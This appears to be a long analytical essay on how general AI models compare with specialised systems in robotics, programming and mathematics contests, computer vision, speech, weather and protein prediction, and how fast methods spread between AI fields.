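Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, a specialised robot model with 35 million parameters. Both were trained on the same robot recordings. On tasks from those recordings, RT-2's two versions succeeded in 91% and 93% of attempts, about the same as RT-1's 92%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or rooms, both versions of RT-2 succeeded in 62% of attempts and RT-1 in 32%. The researchers also gave the robots instructions that require outside knowledge, such as moving a can to a picture of a particular celebrity. The better version of RT-2 succeeded in 60% of these attempts, compared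 with 17% for RT-1.

The larger RT-2 has about 1,600 times as many parameters as RT-1, but size alone can't explain its higher success rate. A 5-billion-parameter version trained from random parameters succeeded in only 9% of attempts under unfamiliar conditions, compared with 42% when training started from the pretrained model. This comparison overstates the benefit of pretraining, because nobody would choose such a large network for so little data. The 30-point gap between RT-2 and RT-1 is a fairer estimate of what robotics gained over a good specialised system.

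The experiment also included MOO, a pipeline in which a vision-language model found the right object and marked it in the camera image with a single coloured pixel, and a small separate network moved the arm. MOO succeeded in 35% of attempts under unfamiliar conditions. The pipeline loses information between its two parts, much as ChatGPT's first voice mode lost the speaker's tone of voice. But a richer connection than one pixel might have narrowed the gap.

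According to Brohan and colleagues, web data did not teach RT-2 any new movements, although the model could use movements from the robot recordings in new situations. It was bad at wiping with a towel, folding one, or picking up an object by its handle. In another test, it correctly found a pen and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the table.

The journalist Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, meaning an early demonstration of what a method can do when it still needs years of work before it is useful.

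### Pooling recordings from different robots

If web data can't supply new movements, data from other robots might. O'Neill and colleagues combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. They then trained the RT-1 and RT-2 designs on data from nine types of robot arm and called the resulting models RT-1-X and RT-2-X.

The researchers did little to make the robots alike. They described every movement with seven numbers but did not align the robots' coordinate systems, so the same seven numbers could move two robots quite differently. The model had to infer from the image which kind of robot it was controlling.

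Laboratories with little data benefited most. Across five small datasets, RT-1-X succeeded on average 50% more often than models trained on each dataset alone. Where a robot already had plenty of data, sharing the small RT-1-X network with other robots made performance worse. On Google's own robot, RT-1-X succeeded in 73% of attempts and RT-1 in 92%. The much larger RT-2-X reached 91%. The small network seems to have lacked the capacity to learn from all the robots' data, a problem that a larger network can ease. But RT-2-X was also pretrained on web data, so its size may not be the only reason it did better.

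The clearest evidence of transfer between robots comes from testing Google's robot on skills that appeared only in recordings of a different arm. The robot succeeded 27.3% of the time with RT-2 and 75.8% with RT-2-X. When the researchers removed the dataset containing those skills from training, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 42.8%. On unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, RT-2-X did no better than RT-2 (61% against 62%). Recordings from other robots therefore added skills, but the ability to handle unfamiliar objects seems to have come mostly from web data.

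Pretraining was again essential. A 5-billion-parameter RT-2-X that started from random parameters succeeded at none of the transferred skills and at 1% of the tasks with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. A pretrained copy then trained only on robot data reached 48.7% and 47% on the same two tests. Keeping web data in the training mixture gave 44.4% and 52%, so it made no consistent difference. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to their more varied robot data. But web data had also added only two points to the 5-billion-parameter RT-2, compared with 11 points for the largest version, so the reason may instead be the model's size.

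### Cleaning homes that the robot has never seen

Google tested RT-2 mostly on moving single objects. *π0.5* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, describes a model that controls a two-armed robot on a wheeled base and tidies kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data. Given a command such as "clean the bedroom", the model first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up pillow", and then produces the movements for it.

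Producing movements one token at a time is slow, so π0.5 uses tokens mainly for learning. In the first stage of training, it predicts text, object locations and compressed action tokens. The second stage adds a smaller network, the action expert, which learns to produce continuous movements by flow matching. Many unified models use this same noise-removal method for images. The finished model takes ten noise-removal steps to produce each short series of movements, and it controls the arms, grippers, base and torso 50 times a second.

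The researchers tested the robot in three real homes and report that it consistently succeeded at putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The tasks took about two to five minutes. The score is roughly the share of steps completed, so moving half the dishes counts as about 50%. A high score therefore doesn't mean the robot usually finished the job.

A more informative experiment varied the number of homes and other locations in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104 while keeping the amount of data the same, so any improvement had to come from variety. Performance in mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. Models trained on mobile-robot data without the broad mixture of other data did much worse, even when the robot data came from the test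 homes.

The researchers then removed parts of the mixture to see which ones mattered:

| Data removed | Whole household tasks | Objects of unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Web images with captions and questions | no significant difference | significantly worse |
| Recordings from other kinds of robot | significantly worse | significantly worse |

Removing web data also made π0.5 significantly worse at choosing the next step. GPT-4, which had no robot training, was the worst planner tested. π0.5 did better when it chose its own steps than when a human expert chose them.

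Web data may matter more than its small effect on household tasks suggests. The model trained without it still started from a vision-language model that had learned from the web, so the experiment measures only the value of further web training. Each model also had ten attempts at each of four tasks, too few to rule out a difference of about ten percentage points. Even so, the results fit those from RT-2 and Open X-Embodiment: web data helps a robot recognise things and decide what to do, but the robot needs robot recordings to learn how to do it.

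The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it could open and close the same drawer several times.

### Newer models and how far to trust the results

Google DeepMind has continued with robot models based on its multimodal Gemini models. The title of *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists "thinking" and "motion transfer" among its advances. Motion transfer means controlling one robot with what another has learned, as Open X-Embodiment did.

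Physical Intelligence reported work on learning from videos of people in December 2025 and a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes in March 2026. In April 2026, it presented π0.7. This model combines Google's Gemma 3, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, and an action expert with 860 million parameters, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

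Physical Intelligence claims in *π0.7* (2026) that its model performs many dexterous tasks as well as specialised versions trained for each one. The company also claims "the first signs of compositional generalization", the ability to combine skills from different tasks to solve a new one. Its examples include using an unfamiliar kitchen appliance and folding laundry with a robot for which the model had no folding data.

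The appliance was an air fryer, and the robot had to cook a sweet potato in it. The training data contained a few related fragments, such as a robot closing an appliance, but no complete demonstration. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time when a person described what to do step by step. The robot could evidently make the necessary movements, but a person had to supply most of the plan. Exame also reports that the model could not make toast from a single command.

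These demonstrations are impressive, but the companies that built the models ran almost all the tests. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu'ils n'ont jamais apprises* points out that there is no common method for checking them independently, since each team chooses its own test conditions and definition of success. Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 with its own earlier models, so it is hard to say how π0.7 ranks against other companies' models. Outsiders also can't easily tell how new a task is when they can't search the training data for similar ones.

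### Learning to navigate from ordinary video

Video could supply some of what captions and photographs lack, because it shows how things move. Tong and colleagues tested this by using their unified model as a simulator for planning a robot's route. They trained one version on 100 billion tokens of navigation recordings, and others on 50 billion tokens of navigation recordings plus 50 billion tokens of other data. They then measured how far each planned path was from the one in a real recording.

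The models trained on mixtures all beat the one trained only on navigation data, even though they were trained on half as much navigation data. Ordinary video helped most, but captioned images and even plain text helped too. In a further experiment, the researchers fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1% to 25%. Performance levelled off once that share reached about 1%.

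Tong and colleagues conclude that the ability comes mainly from general training and needs very little navigation data. But 1% of 200 billion tokens is still 2 billion, or around 1.5 million examples, counting any repeats, since each example contains five images and is about 1,300 tokens long. The rest of the mixture also included videos with written descriptions of the actions in them. These teach a link between an action and what happens next, although they aren't robot recordings.

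The experiment provides little evidence about how physical robots would perform, because the researchers only compared two-second plans with recordings, and no robot moved. The recordings in the second experiment came from a collection that also supplied training data, so it didn't test planning in unfamiliar surroundings. Driving across open ground also requires only three numbers per movement, and the robot doesn't have to grip anything or judge how hard to push.

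The method would also be slow. One round of planning covers two seconds of movement and takes 24,000 noise-removal steps (120 candidate sequences of eight images, with 25 steps per image). The result is good evidence that video helps a model predict the consequences of movement, which is only part of controlling a robot.

### From generating video to moving a robot

Some companies now build robot models from a video generator instead of a vision-language model. They argue that a model able to generate a realistic video of a hand closing a drawer has already learned much about how hands and drawers move. Engineers then only have to teach it which motor commands produce the movement it predicts.

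Black Forest Labs, a German company known for image generators, trained its Flux 3 model on images, video and sound together, according to The Decoder's *Flux 3 generates videos with native audio up to 20 seconds long*. The model combines one transformer with separate encoders and decoders for each modality, including actions. Black Forest Labs and Mimic Robotics used this approach to develop Flux-mimic, a model that controls robots. Black Forest Labs says Flux-mimic is now being tested on production tasks at the carmaker Audi.

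The company claims that training on several modalities gives the model a better grasp of the physical world, since video shows how a scene changes and sound can reveal a mechanical event. The figures in The Decoder's article only measure how often people preferred Flux 3's videos to those of competitors. They are the company's own preliminary results, and they include no success rates for robots. A video can look convincing even if the hand in it grips an object in a way that would fail in a factory.

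Dyna Robotics (2026) says it pretrained its model DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of video filmed from a person's point of view, about 2,500 times as long as the mobile-robot recordings behind π0.5. In its press release, the company claims the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". If independent researchers confirm this, the shortage of robot data will matter much less. For now, it is a vendor's claim, and a model that predicts human movements more accurately doesn't necessarily make a robot more reliable.

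### A better starting point or faster progress?

Merging has given robotics a much better starting point. The evidence is strong because different teams have run experiments that hold the robot data constant and found large gains from pretraining. It is much harder to establish whether robotics now also improves faster.

The π0.5 experiment with 3 to 104 locations came close to testing this. It showed how quickly performance rose as the robot data became more varied, but only for models with broad pretraining. Without the same measurements for models that lacked it, we can't tell whether pretraining made performance rise faster or only raised it by the same amount throughout. Comparing results across years is even harder, because RT-2's figures are mostly success rates for moving single objects, π0.5's are shares of completed steps, and π0.7's air fryer result depends on a person's coaching.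 Exame reports that Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said the company's work was progressing faster than expected, but this is his impression of his own project.

Merging could plausibly speed up progress in robotics, because engineers could improve their robots each time a better base model appears, without recording new robot data. Results from RT-2 give some support for this. With the same robot data, its 55-billion-parameter version succeeded 19 percentage points more often under unfamiliar conditions than its 5-billion-parameter version.

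But robots can use only part of that supply, because they have to react quickly. RT-2's best version could send no more than three commands a second, and π0.7 uses a much smaller base model. Physical Intelligence also credits π0.7's progress mainly to its training recipe, so the improvement since π0.5 can't be attributed to language research alone.

Robot data remains a bottleneck. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who upload recordings from their own robots and train the models further on them. The company says in its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), that a general model substantially reduces the data needed for a new task or robot. If so, each new application should take less time to develop. The announcement gives no figure for the reduction, and developers still have to record a robot doing a new job before it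 can do that job reliably.

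## Which specialised systems have general models replaced, and which survive?

General models now do many jobs that used to need specialised systems, but the companies that build them still sell specialised models as well. In late November 2026, leading systems handled these modalities:

| System | Developer | Takes in | Produces | Does the developer say one network does it all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
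| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | text, images | text | not disclosed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | text, images | text | not disclosed |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | text, images, sound, video | text | not disclosed |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Google | text, images, sound, video | video | not disclosed |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | text, images, sound, video | text | not disclosed |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Alibaba | text, images, sound, video | text, speech | no, text and speech come from separate networks |
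| Rho-1 | Reka | text, images, video | text, images, video, robot actions | yes |

Most of these systems have merged their inputs much further than their outputs. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text as the model's only output. The model can call an image generator as a tool, but it doesn't work with OpenAI's interfaces for speech, transcription or video. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Models* described all the company's latest models as taking in text and images and producing text. Two years earlier, GPT-4o handled sound and produced images in the same network, so OpenAI's leading text model is now less unified than its predecessor. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises professional documents, coding and computer use. These tasks mostly involve text, which may explain why the company felt little need for other outputs.

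Its competitors made similar choices. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the vendors' own pages, lists text as the only output of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic ranks above Claude Opus 5.5 on almost every capability it tested. Gemini 4 Carbon, announced on 10 November in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), can process audio and video but can't generate images or sound. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Muse Wonder, the October successor to Meta's Muse Spark, also takes in all four modalities and outputs text.

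Gemini Omni is Google's attempt to merge the outputs too. *Introducing Gemini Omni* says the model "can create anything from any input", but its first version produces only video. Google promises images and sound later.

Companies still offer specialised products. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* lists four "specialized models" alongside Gemini and Gemini Omni: Veo for video, Lyria for music, Genie for interactive worlds and Gemini Robotics for robots. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* announced two separate generators in July 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of its image generator, Images 2.6, on 4 November.

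A separate product can still be built from a general model. Gemini Robotics is one example, and Google's October 2026 image generator, Nano Banana 2.1, which is built from Gemini 3.6 Flash, is another. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says that the company will use its new general model to develop specialised ones. In these cases, the general model has replaced the untrained network that engineers used to start from, but customers still get a specialised model.

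### Programming and mathematics contests

General models have replaced specialised systems most clearly in contests with written problems. In 2024, OpenAI prepared the system o1-ioi for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI built it from o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how engineers trained it further on programming and added a strategy designed for this contest.

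The strategy first split each problem into its subtasks, because the olympiad gives points for each one. The system wrote 10,000 programs per subtask, ran them on test inputs it had also generated, and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. A scoring procedure then chose up to 50 programs per problem to submit, the same limit the human contestants had. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the field. When OpenAI later allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

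OpenAI then tried o3, a newer general model, on the same problems, without any hand-made procedure for subtasks or for grouping programs. Its engineers generated 1,024 answers per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had done the most computation. Under the normal limit on submissions, o3 scored 396 points, also enough for gold. The model had learned to do some of the checking by itself. On difficult problems, it would write a simple but slow program and compare its results with those of a faster program intended for submission.

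Specialised training was still useful. The contest strategy had improved o1-ioi considerably, and o3 benefited from more reinforcement learning, much of it relevant to programming. But the strategy took engineers considerable effort to design, and it lost its value within months, when a better general model arrived. A company deciding whether to build a specialised system has to consider how long the system's advantage will last.

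Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned by trial and error to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model, which suggests extra points and lines for a diagram, with a program that deduces everything that follows from them. Google DeepMind reports in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

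A year later, a version of Gemini solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limit, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general model, after three former medallists graded its proofs.

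The problems differed between the two years, so the scores alone are weak evidence. Google's general model worked without the translators or the three-day searches, which is stronger evidence. But it had some special preparation for the contest, including training on proofs, a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems.

Specialised systems kept the advantage of writing proofs in Lean, which a computer can check, whereas a proof in English needs an expert to check it. Harmonic, a start-up, reported in *Aristotle* (2025) that its system also solved five of the 2025 problems, with formal proofs. For a mathematician who wants to build on a result without rereading hundreds of pages, a formal proof may be more useful than a few extra points.

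Meta offers some evidence about why larger general models cope well with new tasks. It compared Muse Wonder Full with the older Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in the last phase of training and on tasks it had not. The newer model did better on the untargeted tasks than the older model's results would predict for the same score on the targeted ones. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model. However, Meta chose both sets of tasks. Both models are also general, so the result supports building a bigger general model more directly than it supports abandoning specialised ones.

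### A video generator as a general vision system

Computer vision used to have a separate model for almost every task, such as finding the edges in a photograph, outlining the objects or removing blur. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether a video generator could do such tasks without being trained for them. "Zero-shot" means the model gets an instruction but no examples.

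Researchers at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3 a picture as the first frame of a video and described in words what should happen next. To find edges, for instance, they asked for a video in which the picture gradually turned into a line drawing. They compared a frame of the video with the correct answer. They generated 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured.

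Veo 3 scored 0.77 on edge detection, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. It scored 0.74 on outlining objects, measured as the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area the two cover. It solved 78% of small mazes, while the previous version, Veo 2, solved 14%.

These results are surprisingly good for a model that nobody had trained for these tasks, but they are the best of ten attempts, and for edges and outlines the researchers also used the best frame of each video. A user who didn't already know the answer couldn't pick out the best attempt or frame. The outlining test used easy photographs, with no more than three large objects. Each attempt also required generating eight seconds of video, or 192 frames, to get one usable picture.

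It is also somewhat unclear whether the video generator did the reasoning, because a language model in Veo's interface rewrites the instructions before the generator receives them. Wiedemer and colleagues checked this by giving some of the problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which couldn't reliably solve the visual ones from the picture alone. The video generator is therefore the more likely source of the answers.

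Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to GPT-3, which did many language tasks passably before later models did them well. They expect video models to replace most specialised vision models in the same way. The improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 makes this plausible, but on the evidence in their paper, it hasn't happened yet.

### Outlining objects and transcribing speech

Specialised systems have also improved. SAM 3, which Meta published in November 2025, outlines every object in a picture that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat". In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) tested the model on pictures paired with many such phrases, including some that matched nothing. The score combines the accuracy of the outlines with whether the model correctly judged if the object was present. SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 13.0 for Gemini 2.5, a general model, and 72.8 for people.

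The test favoured SAM 3, because Meta designed both and trained the model on data similar to the test's. Gemini 2.5 is also several generations old. SAM 3's advantage in speed is likely to last longer than its lead on the test. It has about 850 million parameters and, on a powerful chip, processes a picture with more than a hundred objects in 30 milliseconds. That is about 33 pictures a second, fast enough for live video. A general model that writes out each object's position token by token would probably be too slow.

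Specialised and general models are more closely matched in speech transcription. Accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared dozens of systems in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, and one of the most accurate for English was Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, with an average error rate of about 5.6%. Canary-Qwen is a specialised transcription system, but it combines a speech encoder with a small general language model.

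Nvidia's Parakeet, a smaller network that only transcribes, got about 6.1% of words wrong but was roughly eight times faster. On the leaderboard's hardware, it transcribed audio about 3,400 times faster than real time, or about one second for an hour of speech. Assuming the chip rents for $3 an hour, transcribing an hour of speech costs about a tenth of a cent. An hour of speech contains perhaps 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. At the price of $20 per million output tokens that TecAdmin gives for Gemini 4 Carbon from December 2026, writing the transcript would cost 24 cents, before any charge for the audio input.

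The comparison is rough, since Google's price includes its profit and the cost of idle machines, and Google also sells cheaper models. But the difference is more than 200 times, so the specialised system would still be cheaper even if the estimate were far off. A company that transcribes millions of phone calls will probably accept an error rate half a percentage point higher for that saving. A general model is worth its price when someone wants to ask questions about a call, such as what the caller was upset about.

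General models have already taken over some speech work from specialised systems. According to The Decoder, the Qwen team reports an error rate of 6.55% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus across 60 languages, compared with 7.32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team also had its model and several competitors read difficult sentences aloud. Qwen's model got 6.24% of the words wrong, while the system from ElevenLabs, a company that specialises in artificial voices, got 27.70% wrong. These are the developer's own tests, and clear pronunciation doesn't necessarily make a voice pleasant, but the results suggest that specialising in one task doesn't guarantee better performance.

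OpenAI still has separate models for live transcription and translation. The directory *GPT models*, from There's AI For That, lists GPT-Realtime-Whisper for captions and GPT-Realtime-Translate for translating more than 70 languages into 13.

### Weather and proteins

In weather forecasting, specialised AI systems compete mainly with physical simulations and with each other. The standard method divides the atmosphere into small boxes and uses a supercomputer to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) instead trained a network called GraphCast on 39 years of reconstructed weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the two most recent states. Repeating this step 40 times, with each prediction fed back in, gives a ten-day forecast in under a minute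 on one chip.

GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European simulation on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. It has 37 million parameters, about a five-hundredth as many as Rho-1. Its successor, GenCast, uses diffusion to produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues report in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024) that GenCast beat the European centre's own set of forecasts on 97% of the combinations they tested.

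A chatbot can't easily take over weather forecasting, partly because of the form of the data. GraphCast describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points on the globe, or about 236 million numbers in total. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's maximum input as 922,000 tokens, so even at one token per number, a single state of the atmosphere would be about 250 times too long. Engineers could add an encoder that compresses the atmospheric data, as they do for images, but they would also need a decoder that turns the model's output back into accurate values for the whole globe. It isn't obvious what the rest of a general model, such as its knowledge of how to write a contract, would then add to the forecast.

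Predicting the shape of a protein poses a similar problem. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2, from DeepMind, first looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines many such clues to calculate where each atom should be. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its typical error for the protein's backbone in a blind contest was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

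AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, using diffusion to place the atoms. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, found it more accurate than many earlier tools built for one kind of interaction, such as programs that fit drugs into proteins. A broad molecular model therefore replaced narrower ones, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing text.

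Weather and protein models now share methods with the rest of AI, having adopted diffusion and attention from image and language research. Their trained parameters remain separate, though, and there is little sign that combining them with a chatbot's would improve the models.

### Should one network do everything or call specialists?

*Rho-1* (2026), by the AI company Reka, argues that a single network should do as much as possible. It describes the usual alternative as a central model that plans the work and hands parts of it to specialised models. Each handoff takes time, and each specialist sees only a narrow request instead of the whole conversation. Reka trained the 19-billion-parameter Rho-1 model from scratch to work with text, images, video and robot actions in one sequence.

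In Reka's demonstration, a user asks for an aerial picture of a striped lighthouse, then has the model draw a box around the lighthouse and turn the picture into a video. The user then asks for the same video in a snowstorm, with the lighthouse, house and camera movement unchanged. The user doesn't have to describe the lighthouse again, because every earlier picture and sentence is still in the sequence. A separate video generator would need the first video and a precise description of what to keep.

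Rho-1's design resembles SenseNova-U1's, with shared attention but separate layers for the picture or video being generated. Calling it "one network" therefore overstates how uniform it is, but its parts can exchange far more information than a written request could carry.

Reka also says developers can optimise such a system end to end. If the snowstorm comes out wrong, training can adjust every layer that contributed to the mistake, including those that interpreted the request. In a pipeline of separately trained models, training on an error in the video normally adjusts only the video generator.

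A model with a complete record of the conversation can still use it incorrectly. At the end of the demonstration, when the user asked what had changed between the two videos, Rho-1 wrote in its reasoning that the first was sunny "with falling snow", although snow appeared only in the second. Its final answer didn't repeat the mistake. Reka calls this kind of unification a core prerequisite for "physical AGI", meaning general AI that can act in the physical world, but one conversation about a lighthouse is not enough to support that claim.

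There are also good arguments for having a general model call specialists. A developer can replace a specialist without retraining the general model, as OpenAI now can with the text model behind its voice assistant. A small specialist is also cheaper to run, and its answers may be easier to check. GPT-6 Astra already works this way when it runs a calculation in code instead of predicting the digits. It could use a weather model or AlphaFold through the same interface for calling outside functions.

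How much information is lost when a general model hands a task to a specialised one depends on the task. AlphaFold needs a protein's sequence, a short string of letters that is the same whoever asks, so the handoff loses nothing important from the conversation. But a request to make a picture "a bit sadder, like the one before" depends on almost everything that came earlier. That context would be hard to put into a written instruction, and a specialist that received only the instruction would lack details it needs. Even so, the single network in the image-editing experiment beat the two-model pipeline by only about two points.

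General and specialised models can also pass work back and forth. Carion and colleagues connected SAM 3 to a general model for requests that are too complicated for a short phrase, such as finding the person who isn't holding anything. The general model proposes a simple phrase, checks the outlines SAM 3 returns, and either accepts them or tries another phrase. This recovers some of what a single request would lose, but each extra round takes time, and the general model has to detect SAM 3's mistakes.

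### Drexler's forecast of many AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler made an early and detailed case for a world of specialised systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He expected companies to develop many AI services, each performing a limited task such as translating a document or designing a part. He objected to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that can do everything and pursues its own long-term goals.

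Drexler argued that AI can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as proposing designs, running experiments and testing the results, one by one. The collection of AI services would eventually include one that developed new services. It could then extend itself to any task people wanted done, so it would be as general as a single all-purpose agent without anyone having to build one. He accepted that people could build such an agent, but thought it would add little to what the services could already do.

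Drexler expected broad ability to come mainly from combining narrower systems that were developed separately, a forecast that has fared badly for work involving language. Companies instead trained one large model on a huge variety of text, and it learned to translate, write programs and solve olympiad problems. The short life of o1-ioi's contest strategy is a good example of how he underestimated what a general model could learn.

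He was more accurate about science and media. AlphaFold, GraphCast and the separate image and video generators are services in almost exactly his sense, and a general model that calls them as tools is much like the system he described.

The evidence from agents for Drexler's forecast is mixed. Meta designed Muse Wonder to remember a user's circumstances across conversations and to keep working towards a goal when it meets obstacles, which is more than a limited service does. But the user still sets the goals, and Meta designed the model to check with the user before important actions. A defender of Drexler could fairly read his report as saying that a general model provides a new service each time someone gives it a task. Almost any product would then count as a service, however, which would make the forecast very hard to refute.

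Some companies now divide work among many AI agents, as Drexler expected. In Google's programming tool Antigravity, Gemini 4 Neon can direct several Gemini 4 Hydrogen agents working in parallel, according to TecAdmin. But Hydrogen is also a general model, so dividing the work no longer requires a different kind of system for each job.

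## How quickly does an advance in one field now reach the others?

Weather and protein models use attention and diffusion, methods taken from language and image research, although they share no parameters with chatbots. If such borrowing has become fast and routine, merging could speed up AI progress even where no single network does everything.

In a December 2021 Twitter thread, *The ongoing consolidation in AI is incredible*, Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI development at Tesla, described how this borrowing became possible. A decade earlier, he wrote, vision, speech, language and reinforcement learning used such different methods that a researcher in one area couldn't read papers from another. Over the previous two years, the networks in all these areas had begun to look identical. Each was a transformer, which takes about 200 lines of code to write. He concluded that "most improvements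 and ideas can 'copy paste' rapidly across all of AI".

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign about the social effects of technology, took the idea to a much larger audience. Their talk *The AI Dilemma* dates from 9 March 2023 and has 3.6 million views, according to the Center for Humane Technology. Raskin says in it that once engineers could treat images, sound and DNA as kinds of language, "any advance" in one field also meant progress for all the others. Harris talks about pace rather than methods. He says researchers used to make improvements of two or three percent in their separate fields, whereas now "everyone's contributing to one curve".

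Raskin also mentions the 200 lines of code and the copying and pasting, so he was probably repeating Karpathy's observation rather than confirming it independently. He changed Karpathy's "most improvements" to "any advance".

A field advances faster when improvements found in other fields also work in it. Suppose five fields each find improvements worth 2% a year. If no improvement works outside its own field, each field advances by 2% a year. If every improvement works in all five, the rate is 10.4% (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.104). If only a fifth do, it is about 3.6%.

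A shorter delay gives a field a one-time gain in capability but usually doesn't change its yearly rate of progress. A field that copies every useful idea five years late still copies a year's worth of ideas each year. If the delay drops to one year, the field gets four extra years' worth of ideas over a short period, and then the yearly gain returns to what it was. The rate rises if the field can use a larger share of ideas from other fields. It also rises if fields build on each other's ideas in turn, because a shorter delay then makes each round trip faster. Dates of papers and releases can be used to test Karpathy's "rapidly", but they can't establish Harris's single curve.

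### The transformer and trained reasoning

Google published the transformer in June 2017 as a system for translation. In February 2018, *Image Transformer* (Parmar, Vaswani and colleagues) used it to generate small pictures, and in April 2018 *Speech-Transformer* (Dong, Xu and Xu) used it to recognise speech without recurrent layers. Much of the MultiModel, also from June 2017, was convolutional, so it doesn't count as the transformer's first use on photographs or speech.

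The transformer took much longer to reach image recognition. According to Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?*, the Google researcher Alexey Dosovitskiy began working on this only months after the transformer appeared, when he saw it displacing older methods in language. His team released the Vision Transformer in October 2020 and presented it at a conference in May 2021.

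Images were difficult partly because attention compares every token with every other. A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so using each pixel as a token would require about 2.5 billion comparisons in every layer. The team cut the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which leaves 196 tokens and about 38,000 comparisons. A transformer also needs more computation in pretraining than a convolutional network before it becomes the more accurate of the two. Transformers reached robot control later still, with DeepMind's Gato in May 2022, although other groups had already tried them in smaller robot experiments.

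The second method is reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. A model writes out its working, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of working that led to correct answers. OpenAI introduced the method publicly with o1 in September 2024. The announcement already included a score of 78.2% on MMMU, the university-level questions with images. ChatGPT users could upload pictures to o1 from December.

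In March 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Xiaomi used the same kind of training on a model that answers questions about recordings (*Reinforcement Learning Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning*). In May, Jiang, Guo and colleagues trained a model to plan a picture in words before drawing it (*T2I-R1*). Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, which reasons in words before it moves a robot, followed in September.

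| Field | Transformer (from June 2017) | Delay in months | Trained reasoning (from September 2024) | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images | Vision Transformer, October 2020 | 40 | o1, September 2024 | 0 |
| Speech and other sound | Speech-Transformer, April 2018 | 10 | Xiaomi's audio model, March 2025 | 6 |
| Generating images | Image Transformer, February 2018 | 8 | T2I-R1, May 2025 | 8 |
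| Controlling robots | Gato, May 2022 | 59 | Gemini Robotics 1.5, September 2025 | 12 |

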